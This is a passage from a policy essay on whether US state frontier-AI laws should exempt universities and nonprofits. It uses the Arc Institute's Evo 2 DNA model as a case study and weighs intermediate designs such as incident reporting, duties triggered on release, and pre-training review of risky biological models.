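Evo 2 was a joint project of the Arc Institute and Nvidia, with researchers from Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from organisms ranging from bacteria to humans. Scientists can use it to predict whether a mutation is harmful or to write new stretches of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say they published the weights, code and training data so that other scientists could examine and build on the model.

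As a precaution, the developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, before training the model. In tests afterward, the model was poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned. When testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random.

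Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task might get around this protection. Hanke and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Evo 2, cite research in which training open-weight biological models on viral data made them better at tasks relevant to misuse. The Arc Institute can't prevent others from training its models this way, and its *Evo 2* (2026) reports more than 100,000 downloads of them from Hugging Face alone.

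The same update reports that researchers had a further-trained version design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and that 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. In an August New York Times article about viruses that Arc scientists had created with AI, Zimmer (2026) reported both hopes for medicine and the worry that someone could use the technology to invent a dangerous pathogen.

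None of the three state laws covers Evo 2. Brixi and colleagues estimate that its training took 2.25 × 10^24 operations, a little over 2% of the laws' threshold and less than a quarter of even a 10^25 threshold. A much larger version might also fall outside the laws because a frontier model has to be general-purpose. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether such a version meets that requirement. Evo 2's developers call it a "biological foundation model" with generalist abilities, and its training data cover all the domains of life, but it works only with genetic sequences.

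Suppose a future Evo model used 2 × 10^26 operations in training, almost 90 times as many as Evo 2, and a court considered it general-purpose. New York's exemption would not cover the Arc Institute, which is neither an accredited college nor in New York. If the institute's revenue was no more than $500 million, it would have only the basic duties of a frontier developer in each of the three states whose law applied to it. It would not have to remove viruses from the training data, test whether this had worked or publish the results, all of which it did voluntarily for Evo 2.

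Nvidia could have heavier duties for the same model. Some of its staff were core members of the Evo 2 team, and if they played the same role again, Nvidia might also count as a frontier developer. Because its revenue is far above $500 million, it would then have to apply a safety framework to the model.

Evo 2 complicates the arguments on both sides. It shows that a nonprofit can take risks seriously without a legal duty to do so, but also that non-commercial developers can release powerful tools in a field where the worst accidents could be catastrophic. The exemption makes no difference to Evo 2, because compute thresholds miss smaller, specialized models like it. Newsom warned of this gap when he vetoed SB 1047.

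### Nonprofit status

A nonprofit has no owners to pay profits to, which removes one reason to rush a release. But it can still charge for access to its models, compete for donors and own a company that has investors.

OpenAI did the last of these. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so it could do research without having to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors limited returns, because it needed more money for computing than it expected to raise from donations. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, in October 2025. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, so a carelessly written exemption for organizations "controlled by a nonprofit" could cover OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies in the world.

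OpenAI's history is weaker evidence against an exemption for organizations that remain purely nonprofit. Before 2019, OpenAI had not trained any model with close to 10^26 operations, and a well-written exemption would have ended when it took investors' money. It had also been cautious at times, as in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over the following nine months. More generally, frontier training costs so much that a nonprofit may have to become more commercial to pay for it. A legislature that exempts nonprofits should expect some to do so before, or soon after, they train a frontier model.

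Exempting universities but no independent institutes would be the opposite mistake. The Arc Institute's co-founder Patrick Hsu is also a professor at Berkeley, and Brian Hie, who led Evo 2 with him, is a professor at Stanford. If New York's exemption applied in California, their model would be exempt if they trained it as university research but not if they trained it at Arc, even though the scientists, data and danger would be the same.

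Lawmakers have practical reasons to give lighter duties to universities but not to all nonprofits. Regulators can check a list of accredited colleges in minutes, while almost anyone can set up a nonprofit and call it a research institute. Universities also have permanent administrators and review boards, and most depend on federal grants they would not want to lose. But those boards do not review the dangers of new models, so having them is a weak reason to treat a university's training run as safer.

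### Intermediate designs

Legislators could choose something between a full exemption and the same duties for everyone. Other laws and proposals already include several such designs, each of which addresses different objections.

One option is to exempt university and nonprofit developers from every duty except incident reporting. This would largely meet the objection about cost, because a lab that had no incidents would have almost nothing to do. Regulators would also learn whether academic models were causing problems, which they do not under New York's full exemption. California and Illinois already come close to this design for developers with revenue of $500 million or less, though these developers must also publish a transparency report.

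Incident reporting would do less for security unless legislators changed the definition of an incident. In Illinois, hackers could steal a university's frontier model and the university would have nothing to report until someone was hurt, whereas New York's 2025 bill counted the theft as an incident. Incident reporting also doesn't stop a lab from publishing a dangerous model.

The exemption could end on public release. Researchers could train and study a model freely but would have to meet the law's requirements before publishing it. This would address the objection that nobody can recall published weights. It would also protect most of what academic freedom covers, since the state would have no role until the lab wanted to release the model.

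The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts research and development until a developer puts a model on the market or into service, and it separately exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. A US state would need different wording, because under the EU act a model reaches the market only through commercial activity, and a university's free release might not count as commercial.

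A federal discussion draft also separates development from release, though for a different purpose. It would override state laws on model development for three years but preserve state laws on distributing and using AI, according to UIDP, a group that works on partnerships between universities and companies. UIDP notes that the draft does not give higher education a blanket exemption.

Ending the exemption when a model is released would not protect its weights from theft before release, and it would place the burden on the labs that share the most. It would improve safety only if the law required some testing at release, and a basic transparency report does not require any. For biological models, *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes evaluations during an embargo period, before a model becomes widely available. That would add testing, but other scientists would have to wait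 longer for the weights.

A state could exempt any institution that meets its definition of a research organization, whether or not it is a college. It could adapt the definition in the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets researchers copy large amounts of text and data for analysis. That definition covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is scientific research, if they are not for profit, put all their profits back into research or have a public-interest mission that an EU member state recognizes. It excludes a body if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

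This would meet the objection that New York treats similar research differently. The Allen Institute, the Arc Institute and the Flatiron Institute would probably qualify alongside Cornell. OpenAI would have qualified in 2015, but its subsidiary would not have in 2019, because it could pay returns to investors. The rule on preferential access would also help with sponsored projects, which New York's exemption leaves unclear. This approach would not satisfy people who think only a model's danger matters, and someone would have to check each organization's finances and contracts.

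Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing risky biological model projects before training, whoever runs them. A project would need a review if its developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability, such as predicting how a virus might escape immunity, or if they planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would weigh the risks against the benefits and could recommend changes, such as removing some of the data. The reviews would be voluntary at first. If they proved useful and practical, they could become mandatory for models that might contribute to a pandemic.

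This design best answers the objection that danger depends on the model. It applies regardless of the developer's legal form or the amount of compute, so it could cover a model like Evo 2, which the state laws do not. Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction of biological models to need a review, which would limit the burden on academics. The design suits biology because developers usually know what a specialized model is for before they build it. They find it much harder to predict the capabilities of general-purpose models, which are the ones the state laws cover.
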